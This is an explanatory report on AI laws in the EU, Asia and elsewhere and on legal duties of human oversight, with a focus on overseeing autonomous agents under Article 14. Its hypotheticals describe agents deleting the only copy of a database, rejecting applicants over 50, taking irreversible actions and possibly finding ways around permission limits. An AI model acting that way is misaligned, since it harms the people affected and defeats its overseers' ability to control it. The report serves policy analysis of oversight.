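Their point about resources is easier to measure. The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, spread over six units, some of which promote AI rather than regulate it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit. METR, a private organisation that tests advanced models mainly for the risks of autonomous behaviour, employed 30 people for that task alone. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earned $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000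 to $175,000 at the British government's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical staff at METR. It is also unclear where the AI Office would get the computing power to test the largest models.

Self-assessment is normal in EU product law, which is a fair defence of using it in the AI Act. Manufacturers of many ordinary goods declare their own compliance, and the authorities check some of them afterwards. But this method depends on the authorities having enough people to carry out the checks, so the staff shortage matters more.

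The amendment says the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but it names no sum and leaves the funding subject to the EU's normal budget procedure. The EU also added two practical measures for the systems that the office supervises. The office can appoint outside experts and auditors, so it need not employ every specialist itself, and it can recover its costs from companies that break the rules. These measures do little to help the office notice problems in the first place.

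In November 2026 several organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar complaint in a letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they warned that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. One of the organisations was The Future Society, where Gardhouse and Oueslati work, so the letter is not fully independent support for their argument. The same month, the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society groups, discussed whether to advise on AI agents or AI companions.

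## General AI laws and treaties outside the EU

South Korea's duties on AI in sensitive areas took effect in January 2026, almost two years before the EU's equivalent duties are due to start. But the maximum fine for breaking the Korean duties is about $20,000, and the government is mostly not imposing fines yet. Other Asian governments have moved further from the EU's approach. The table covers the national measures in force.

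| Measure | Adopted | Duties apply from | Human control | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | People must manage and supervise high-impact AI | Up to 30 million won, only after a company ignores a corrective order |
| China: generative AI measures | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Providers must stop illegal output and correct the model | Warnings, suspension of the service, penalties under other laws |
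| China: labelling measures | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | None | Penalties under other laws |
| China: Cybersecurity Law amendment | 28 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | None for companies; the state is to strengthen AI risk monitoring | Up to 10 million yuan for the gravest security failures |
| China: measures on human-like AI | April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | Providers must intervene when a user is in danger | Warnings, suspension of the service, penalties under other laws |
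| Japan: AI Promotion Act | 28 May 2025 | 4 June 2025, and in full from 1 September 2025 | None | None |
| Vietnam: Law on Artificial Intelligence | 10 December 2025 | 1 March 2026, later for existing systems | People must be able to control the system and intervene | Left largely to government decrees |
| Kazakhstan: Law on Artificial Intelligence | 17 November 2025 | 18 January 2026 | "Controllability" is a general principle | Administrative fines |

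### South Korea

South Korea's AI law aims to protect human rights and dignity while strengthening national competitiveness, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Much of the law promotes the AI industry, and it bans no uses of AI.

Its main category is "high-impact AI", which covers systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in one of ten areas, and the government can add more areas by decree. The list includes hiring, lending and school assessment, as the EU's does, but more of it concerns infrastructure such as energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport. An AI agent that adjusts the chemicals at a waterworks therefore works in a listed area, but one that manages an online shop's servers does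 not, even if it could delete the only copy of the customer database.

A company must check whether its system is high-impact before offering it, and can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. Under the ministry's guidelines, a system is high-impact only if it is in a listed area and has a serious enough effect. In a column in 정 (2026), *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, the lawyer Lee Geun-woo compares two hiring tools. One corrects spelling mistakes in CVs, while the other scores and ranks applicants, which in practice determines who is rejected. Lee doubts that having a person make the final decision would help the company if that person simply copies the ranking, and points out that a system with only an "approve" button leaves a record that the human involvement was a formality.

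South Korea's AI Framework Act requires companies that offer high-impact AI to manage its risks, be able to explain its results, protect users and keep records. They must also ensure "human management and supervision", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) paraphrases it. The EU's requirement is much longer and specifies that the overseer must be able to interrupt the system. A Korean company has more freedom to choose a method, but less guidance to point to if the ministry later decides that its supervisor was ineffective.

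Who owes these duties is less clear. The Act covers "AI business operators", including companies that develop AI or build another firm's AI into their own products or services. Lee Kwang-wook, another lawyer at the same firm, explains in 이 (2026), *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that a company does not become an operator merely by using AI for internal work, such as summarising documents. Suppose an insurer buys an agent to sort job applications. The vendor is an operator, but the insurer may not be, even though only its recruiters are in a position to notice that the agent is rejecting everyone over 50. Under the EU Act, the insurer would be a deployer, with its own duties once the rules apply.

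At an event in Seoul on 16 November, Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee criticised South Korea's AI Basic Act for leaving it unclear who owes which duties (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Kang also said the Act lacked adequate procedures for establishing responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident.

Article 32 of the Act separately covers the most powerful systems, whatever their use. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science minister, according to ECIPE's *Korea's New AI Law*. The government's draft decree set the threshold at a total of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) used in training. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* notes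 that a system must also meet criteria announced by the minister. A system can be subject to both sets of duties, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. If the waterworks agent ran on such a model, the model's developer would have to prepare for safety incidents, and the company offering the agent would have to arrange for people to supervise it.

Enforcement is the weak point. If a company breaches the high-impact duties, the ministry first issues a corrective order and can fine the company only if it disobeys, by up to 30 million won, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). That fine is trivial for a large company, but the order itself may matter more because it specifies exactly what the company must change.

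The ministry is also running a grace period of at least a year, until late January 2027 at the earliest. According to the US International Trade Administration, the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines during this period, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations. The duties already apply, however, so a company whose hiring system has no human supervision is breaking the law now.

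Before the AI Basic Act took effect, civil society groups called the planned regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry argued that it would "hinder AI competitiveness" (Lee 2025, *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*). The groups were right about the penalties. Industry has a better case about uncertainty, because a company may have to pay lawyers just to find out whether the Act covers it.

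Members of the National Assembly proposed nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One bill would require companies to set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. This would address the problem of the deleted database more directly than anything in the current list of uses. Another would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety.

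In November, South Korea's national AI strategy committee decided to amend existing laws before writing new ones, except in defence and security. The AI Basic Act does not cover those areas, and the government plans separate legislation for them (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

### China

China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. Instead, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, has worked with other ministries to issue separate measures as problems arise. This approach has let China regulate quickly. It had binding rules for services like ChatGPT nine months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

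Those rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, apply to services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use such AI without offering it to the public. A provider is treated as the producer of the service's output and is responsible for it. If it finds illegal content, it must stop generating and spreading it, remove it, correct the model through further training, and report the matter to the authorities. If it finds someone using the service for illegal activities, it must warn that person or restrict, suspend or end their access, and report the matter. Some services also need a security assessment and a filing before release.

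This protects against some malicious use. A fraudster who uses a public chatbot to write convincing letters from a bank should lose access once the provider notices. But the same rules also serve censorship. The measures require output to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power, so "illegal content" includes political speech that would be lawful in most democracies. The provider and, ultimately, the state hold control, and users get no right to have a person review what the system does.

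The labelling measures are meant to let people recognise synthetic content after it has left the service that made it. The provider must add a label that people can see or hear, and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the service. Platforms then check uploads for the hidden label and, if they find it, must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it is missing, they mark the content as possibly AI-generated when the uploader declares that AI made it, and as suspected when they only detect signs of AI. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label, but a determined forger can avoid labelling by using a model that runs on a home computer and never adds one. Labelling is therefore more useful for ordinary synthetic content than for deliberate deception, unless platforms are good at detecting unlabelled files.

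The amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added AI to a statute passed by the national legislature, which ranks above the ministries' measures. Its AI article mainly sets tasks for the state, such as supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives companies no new duty to keep AI under human control. The amendment's higher fines cover network security in general, but they could apply in cases involving AI agents, for instance if an operator's poor security let an agent disable a power grid's computers.

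The most recent of these Chinese measures covers AI companions and other services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional connection with users. The regulator's December 2025 draft would require providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user explicitly threatened suicide. The takeover requirement is one of the most literal forms of human control in any AI rule. Providers would have to monitor intimate conversations closely enough to know when to step in.

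These measures address illegal content, impersonation and unlabelled pictures, but none deals directly with an agent that acts against its operator's wishes, for example by deleting a database. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 does cover loss of control, but only as guidance.

### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act mainly aims to increase the development and use of AI. It set up a headquarters for AI policy, made up of all government ministers and led by the prime minister, and required the government to adopt a national AI plan, which it did in December 2025. Companies that use AI in their business are to try to improve their work with it and must cooperate with the government's measures. The Act has no high-risk category and does not require human oversight.

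One of the Act's principles states that improper development or use of AI could assist crime, leak personal information or infringe copyright, and calls for transparency in response. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which improper use has harmed people's rights, and can then give companies guidance, advice and information. The Act does not allow the government to fine companies or order them to switch a system off.

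Defenders of this approach argue that Japan already has laws on crime, privacy, copyright and product safety, and that a company will tell the government more about a problem if the government cannot use the information to fine it. Japanese companies also usually take official guidance seriously. The approach had an early test in January 2026, when users of the chatbot Grok were making sexualised pictures of real people. The Cabinet Office asked X, the social network where the pictures spread, to improve its safeguards. Several other governments were also pressing X, and some could threaten it with fines or a block, so it is difficult to know how much Japan's request achieved. A foreign company with little business in Japan would have less reason to comply with such a request.

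### Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Vietnam's law is closer to the EU's. It sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk, and one of its general principles is that people should be able to control an AI system and intervene in its decisions. This principle is broader than Article 14 of the EU Act, which covers only high-risk systems, but a broad principle is hard to enforce until someone specifies what a company has to build. Systems already in use when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance.

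Kazakhstan's law also sorts AI systems into three levels of risk, and it separately classifies them by how autonomous they are. Classifying by autonomy makes sense for AI agents because it separates a tool that suggests a payment from one that makes it. The law bans some uses, including social scoring and techniques that manipulate people without their awareness. But the fines are small by international standards, so the law's effect depends on whether officials can persuade companies to comply.

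### Countries without a general law

Of the larger countries without a general AI law, Brazil is the closest to adopting one. Its Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies must still approve the bill and may change it. The Senate's version resembles the EU Act. It would ban some uses of AI, require human supervision of high-risk systems and give people the right to have a person review certain automated decisions. Fines could reach 50 million reais (about $9 million) or 2% of turnover.

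Canada's government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, C-27. The act would have let the minister order a company to stop using or offering a high-impact system if it created a serious risk of imminent harm. But the bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so Members of Parliament were voting on duties without knowing which systems they would cover. The government later proposed a list of categories, but the bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025. A voluntary code from 2023 remains for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI, and its principles include human oversight and monitoring.

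The United Kingdom chose not to have a general AI law. In a white paper in March 2023, the government set out five principles, including safety and fairness, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. For example, the medicines regulator would oversee diagnostic software and the financial regulator would oversee lending. In July 2024 a new government promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill a year later. The argument for this approach is that a medical regulator understands hospitals better than a new AI authority would. Its weakness is that a general-purpose agent may cause problems in a field with no regulator, or in several fields at once.

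### The Council of Europe's convention

The framework convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in September 2024 is the main attempt to set a common minimum standard for all these countries by treaty. States that join promise to keep the use of AI, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have measures to identify and reduce risks, offer remedies for violations, and give people affected by an AI system enough information to contest its decisions. They must also assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but need not impose one.

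The convention fully covers a city that uses an AI agent to decide who keeps a housing benefit, because the city is a public authority. It also covers a company running the agent on the city's behalf. For other private companies, such as an insurer using the same agent to reject claims, each state declares whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures" instead. Declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database show that Norway has chosen to apply the principles and Ukraine has chosen other measures. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), voluntary measures can be enough, so a state could meet this obligation partly through a code of conduct that companies are free to reject.

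The commitment to human control is also loose. Article 8 requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements", but oversight can mean audits, codes of practice or even education programmes. The drafters only "encouraged" states to ensure that it includes human oversight. A government could therefore comply without requiring anyone to be able to stop the housing agent, provided it had other adequate safeguards.

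Three exemptions narrow the treaty further. It does not cover national defence. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though these must still respect international law. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That condition could bring a test under the treaty if the agent gets out of the laboratory. If the agent can reach hospital records on the open internet, for example, the developer can hardly argue that the test had no potential to interfere with privacy. A test in which the agent damages only the laboratory's own computers would probably remain exempt.

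Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law told SecurityWeek that the treaty's principles were "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they raised doubts about whether anyone could enforce them. The drafters argue that general wording can survive changes in technology and fit very different legal systems. This argument has some merit, since a detailed list of duties would probably have kept the United States, Japan and Ukraine from signing. But the general wording also means that a government that already has human rights laws needs to change little when it signs.

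The convention relies mainly on the states that join it to check that it is followed. Each state must give a supervisory body the independence, powers and resources to do its job, and must report to the other parties within two years of joining. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention sets no fine for a state that breaches it, and a state can leave at any time.

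In late October 2026 the convention had only one of the five ratifications it needs and was not in force. The EU had ratified it on 15 May, after the European Parliament gave its consent in the *Legislative resolution of 11 March 2026* (2026). Three of the five ratifications must come from Council of Europe members. No EU country had signed in its own name, so these three would most likely come from the 15 members that had signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The convention enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification. Even if four states had ratified on 6 December 2026, it would not have entered into force until 1 April 2027.

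### What each approach tries to control

These laws differ most in what they treat as the thing to be controlled: the use, the content, the model or the company.

South Korea, Vietnam and the Brazilian Senate's bill focus mainly on how AI is used. Supporters argue that the danger depends on the setting. A wrong answer from a recipe chatbot is a nuisance, but one at a waterworks could poison people, so they think regulators should concentrate on high-risk uses. This approach also spares most small companies from paperwork. However, it requires a list of high-risk uses written in advance, and a general-purpose agent can do serious damage in a setting that is not on the list.

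China's AI rules focus mainly on content. Supporters of this approach point out that a forged video harms people by spreading, and that the service that makes it and the platform that carries it can both stop it. Regulators can also check for a label without understanding how the model works. These are good arguments for regulating deepfakes and fraud this way, but they barely apply to an agent whose harmful output is a command to a computer rather than something people read or watch.

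Korea's Article 32 regulates the model itself. The argument for this is that a powerful model has its abilities, including the ability to help an attacker or act in ways nobody intended, before anyone chooses a use for it. Very few companies can afford to train such models, so a regulator can keep track of them. But computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. A fixed threshold will gradually miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch.

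Other supporters of regulation would regulate the company first, arguing that safety depends on how a developer runs its business, including its security, its testing and what it does with models it never sells. Some US state laws on frontier models partly take this approach by placing their heaviest duties on large developers. Japan also relies on companies, but through cooperation rather than threats. Rules for companies can cover an agent that misbehaves inside the laboratory, before it has any users or published content. They are less effective once a company has released a model's files for anyone to download.

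## Human oversight as a legal duty

Most of the laws described so far call for human oversight, but few specify what a company must do to provide it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives the most detail. It covers only high-risk systems and will not apply before December 2027.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The duty covers how the system is designed, not whether users actually oversee it.

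Under Article 14(4), the system must be designed so that the person overseeing it can do five things. The first is to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong. For software that ranks job applications, this might mean knowing that it handles foreign degrees poorly, and noticing if the share of rejected applicants suddenly doubles.

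The overseer must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A provider cannot build this awareness into a product but can make it easier, for example by asking recruiters to record their own opinion before the ranking appears.

The next ability is to interpret the output correctly. A recruiter who sees a score of 82 needs to know whether it predicts job performance or only measures how closely the CV matches the advertisement.

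The overseer must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. If a recruiter's software hides every candidate ranked below the top fifty, she cannot choose to interview them and so lacks this ability, even if her job description says she has it.

Finally, she must be able to intervene or to stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state". Halting safely is a more demanding requirement than having a stop button. It is safe to stop a ranking tool at any moment, but software that is adjusting the chlorine at a waterworks may do more harm if it freezes halfway through.

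All five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. The Act comes closest to requiring human approval of each decision in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as face recognition that picks a person out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

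Whether an overseer really has these abilities is hard to check from outside. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, stresses that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, not merely one who is present. A regulator mostly sees procedure, such as a record that the company appointed and trained someone. Bauer runs a compliance firm, but other work suggests the same. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, propose seven checks for human agency and oversight, including whether an operator can take control at any time and whether the logs would reveal tampering. They classify all seven as checks on controls rather than tests of performance. An assessor who used only this list would learn that the recruiter has an override button, but not whether she would notice a bad ranking and press it.

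### The split between provider and deployer

A provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and take steps to ensure they use it according to its instructions. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

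Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap here. Suppose the provider of the insurer's hiring agent specifies that a recruiter should read fifty rejected applications a day. The insurer appoints an experienced recruiter, trains her and gives her authority to overrule the agent, but she has so much other work that she never reads them. On their reading, the insurer may still have met its legal duties. Its only explicit oversight duty is to appoint a suitable person. The general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight arrangements, and the monitoring duty requires little more than watching.

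The insurer's position looks weaker than that. Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions to describe the human oversight measures, so ignoring those measures means ignoring the instructions. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests that they have to implement them. And a recruiter with no time has hardly received the "necessary support". Still, the EU's legislators never stated explicitly that deployers must carry out the measures, and a company facing a fine would certainly point that out.

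A more serious weakness is that the deployer's duties depend so much on the provider's instructions. If the provider writes only that a qualified person should supervise the agent, the insurer has almost no specific steps to follow. The provider can then argue that it left the details to the deployer, while the deployer argues that it followed the instructions.

### The right to a human decision

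The right to a human decision comes from data protection law. An applicant rejected by an insurer cannot use Article 14 of the AI Act to demand that a person look at her application, but the Act entitles her to know that the insurer used a high-risk system and, for some decisions, to receive an explanation of the system's role.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right applies whether or not the system is high-risk or uses AI. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract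 or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A company could try to get around the word "solely" by paying a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal. The EU's data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines from 2018, which state that the human involvement must be more than a token gesture and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

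SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts and sells them to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It told her the score and outlined the method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA had a different defence, arguing that Article 22 did not apply to it because the bank had made the decision.

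The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective protection, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say that the bank had decided. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if nobody complains. It left a German court to decide whether national law authorised the scoring.

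*AI Agents Under EU Law* lists Article 22 among the rules that recruitment agents trigger, so the ruling matters for the hiring agent. If recruiters nearly always follow the agent's ranking, the ranking could count as the decision, even if a person signs the rejection letters. But the Court did not specify how closely the bank has to follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it, so a company whose recruiters depart from the ranking one time in five cannot be sure whether the ranking counts as the decision.

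In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The current text can be read to mean that automation is never "necessary" for a contract if a person could have made the same decision. The proposal would rule out that reading, making it much easier for an online lender to automate its refusals, although applicants could still ask for human intervention afterwards. The proposal was in a separate bill from the one that became the 2026 AI Act amendment, so that amendment did not change Article 22.

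### Colorado's right to human review

Colorado defines more precisely what the human has to do. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect, with a narrower one. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, people may request "meaningful human review" when an automated tool has materially influenced a decision that went against them. The law covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services.

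In Colorado, the reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, and consider the available relevant evidence. The reviewer must also know enough about the tool to understand its limitations and the main factors behind its output. A review is meaningful only if the reviewer "does not default to the system output". This is stricter than the EU rule, which requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

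Colorado's law covers more than Article 22 because it includes tools that only rank or score people for a human decision-maker. But a company has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the law's definitions do not explain. An employer that rejects 10,000 applicants a month could argue that rereading applications on request would cost too much. The review also comes after the decision, so it can correct an unfair rejection but cannot stop a faulty tool from producing thousands more.

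Nobody could use this right yet on 6 December 2026, because the law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, together with California's rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's attorney general has to adopt implementing rules by the same date. The office filed a draft in August, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reads the draft as strengthening the reviewer's independence.

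In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw points out that this promise is not binding.

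A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI challenging Colorado's AI legislation could matter more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's summary, warns that the case could delay the new law. In June the legal news site LawFuel reported that a court order barred the state from enforcing the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI is to file within 28 days of the final rules. Individuals cannot sue under the law, so if the order still stands on 1 January, rejected applicants will have a right to human review that nobody can yet enforce.

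### An agent that takes a step every second

These rules work best when a machine produces a result and a person then acts on it. The hiring agent acts without waiting for a person. Suppose it takes one step a second. Most steps are trivial, such as opening a file, but it also emails rejections, offers interview slots, and deletes the files of rejected applicants. If a recruiter needed ten seconds to check each step, the insurer would need ten recruiters doing nothing else, and they could have read the applications themselves instead.

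The recruiter can still learn the agent's general limitations from its documentation. She can monitor it only through summary figures such as the rejection rate, and after weeks of normal figures she will probably check them less carefully. Interpreting its output is harder than reading a score, because a single rejection may result from forty steps, including a web search that found a different person with the same name.

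Overriding the agent is the most difficult part. The recruiter can disregard a ranking tool's output before it affects an applicant, but the agent's output is the sent email, which takes effect immediately. She can write to the applicant again, but by then the applicant may have taken another job. If the agent has deleted the only copy of a file, she cannot reverse that. The stop button would work, but she would first need a reason to press it, and some applicants would already have their rejections while others were only half assessed.

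If the agent managed the insurer's servers instead, Article 14 would usually not apply, because that work is on the high-risk list only if the software is a safety component of critical infrastructure.

### The argument that agents defeat Article 14

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 presupposes a kind of control that is difficult to establish over AI agents. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

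1. A high-risk system complies with Article 14 only if a person can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
2. Effective oversight consists of the abilities in Article 14(4), as far as they are appropriate and proportionate.
3. A person can monitor and interpret a system only if they can make sense of its behaviour in time to act.
4. A person can reverse an output, or stop the system in a safe state, only if it is technically possible to undo or halt what the system does.
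5. Many agents act too fast, and in ways that people understand too poorly, for anyone to follow them. Some of their actions are irreversible.
6. Therefore, nobody can effectively oversee these agents in the way Article 14 requires.

Gardhouse and colleagues say agents are hard to oversee because they act fast, they interact with other agents, and people have a limited understanding of how they reach their decisions. The usual emergency tools may also fail. An automatic kill switch shuts a system down when a particular event occurs, so someone has to anticipate that event, which is hard for an agent that works in unfamiliar situations. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, but that state may not exist once the agent has done something irreversible. The company that sells the agent may not be able to help much either. If it rents the underlying model, the model's developer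 does not have to give it enough detail about the model's behaviour for close oversight.

The argument's legal steps are easier to dispute. Article 14 requires a person only to "duly monitor" the system, not to follow every action as it happens. The abilities to disregard, override *or* reverse an output are alternatives, so a provider could comply without making everything reversible. This helps with a ranking, which a recruiter can ignore, but much less with an email the agent has already sent, which can only be reversed. The argument therefore succeeds against agents that take irreversible actions without any prior check, and is weaker against other agents.

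One can also accept every step of this argument and conclude instead that selling an agent for high-risk uses is illegal, once the duties apply, if nobody can effectively oversee it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* similarly concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts over time in ways that nobody can trace. On this view, Article 14 works as intended and the agent has to change. It is unclear whether authorities would keep a popular product off the market on this ground.

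### Setting the limits in advance

The most developed reply to the argument is to do most of the oversight before the agent starts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, agree that a person cannot supervise an agent step by step without defeating the purpose of having one. They propose that the person responsible write an "agenda" of rules, limits and values, along with the conditions under which the agent must hand over to a human. The agent works within the agenda. Afterwards the person reads the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda for the next round.

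For the hiring agent, the agenda might forbid rejecting anyone because of a career break, require the agent to refer any application it is unsure about to a person, and stop the agent if the rejection rate for any age group rises above a set level. A person would still intervene, but under conditions chosen beforehand.

Baum and colleagues argue that this is compatible with Article 14. Being able to inspect what the agent did helps people understand and monitor it. Expressing the agenda as reasons rather than a bare list of rules helps them interpret its behaviour. Being able to change the agenda, together with tripwires and hand-overs, helps them override and stop it. Baum and colleagues do not match any part of their scheme to the remaining ability in Article 14, staying alert to over-reliance. This omission is important because reading logs is the kind of routine task that people start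 to do carelessly.

They acknowledge that written agendas and inspection records could become "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator and changes nothing. A more basic limitation is that their account is about one person supervising an agent, and they say it would need further work to cover several people sharing the oversight or an institution in charge. Most deployers of high-risk systems, including the insurer, are institutions. They also think agents in use today do not meet their conditions, and that companies should postpone high-risk deployments if the conditions are necessary and cannot yet be met.

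Limits on what the agent can do are more reliable than rules it is supposed to follow. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends restricting an agent's permissions outside the language model. If the insurer only instructs the agent not to delete files, the model may misunderstand or ignore the instruction. Without permission to delete files, the agent can't do so unless it finds a way around the restriction.

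### Approving only the steps that matter

Permissions can also be conditional, as in Singapore's framework, so that the agent prepares a serious step and a person approves it. If 20 of the hiring agent's 3,600 hourly steps are irreversible, one recruiter has three minutes to check each of them, compared with one second per step when checking everything. Requiring approval restores the gap between output and effect, at least for those steps, which answers the strongest part of the argument against Article 14.

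Someone still has to decide in advance which steps are serious, and some harm builds up from steps that are not serious on their own. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and declines low-priority meetings. Each refusal is reasonable, but together they cut a student off from supervision. Similarly, a recruiter could approve hundreds of individually defensible rejections without noticing that the agent was turning away nearly everyone over 50. Approval therefore has to be combined with regular checks on the overall pattern. Approval also costs money, and the more steps a company sends to a person, the less it gains from using an agent.

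### The draft European standard

The draft European standard prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, should make it clearer how much of this a provider must do. It is meant to translate Articles 12 to 14 of the Act into technical requirements. If it becomes a harmonised standard, providers that follow it will have a presumption of conformity.

In early 2026 it was still a confidential working draft and had not reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* expects any standard for Article 14 to deal with the oversight gap that autonomous multi-step systems create, but this is an inference from the Act's requirements, not a description of the draft's wording. The Future Society, Gardhouse's organisation, was more pessimistic and predicted that the standards would probably not fully address the risks of agents.

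The standard was still unfinished in October. A company that plans to sell a hiring agent in December 2027 has to design the agent's oversight well before then. For now, it has to work from the wording of Article 14, and it may later have to rebuild parts of the product to meet the standard.

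## Whether human overseers catch AI errors

A legal duty of human oversight protects people only if the overseer notices when an AI system is wrong and corrects it. Well over a hundred experiments have tested whether people do this. The results are mostly discouraging, though people do well under some conditions.

### What researchers knew before agents

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. Because of automation bias, people miss problems that the software fails to flag, and they follow its wrong advice even when they have evidence against it. They also override correct advice, so an official with the power to overrule an algorithm may make its decisions worse.

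*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did separately and together. To compare different tasks, the researchers expressed each gap in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a fairly large effect, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone.

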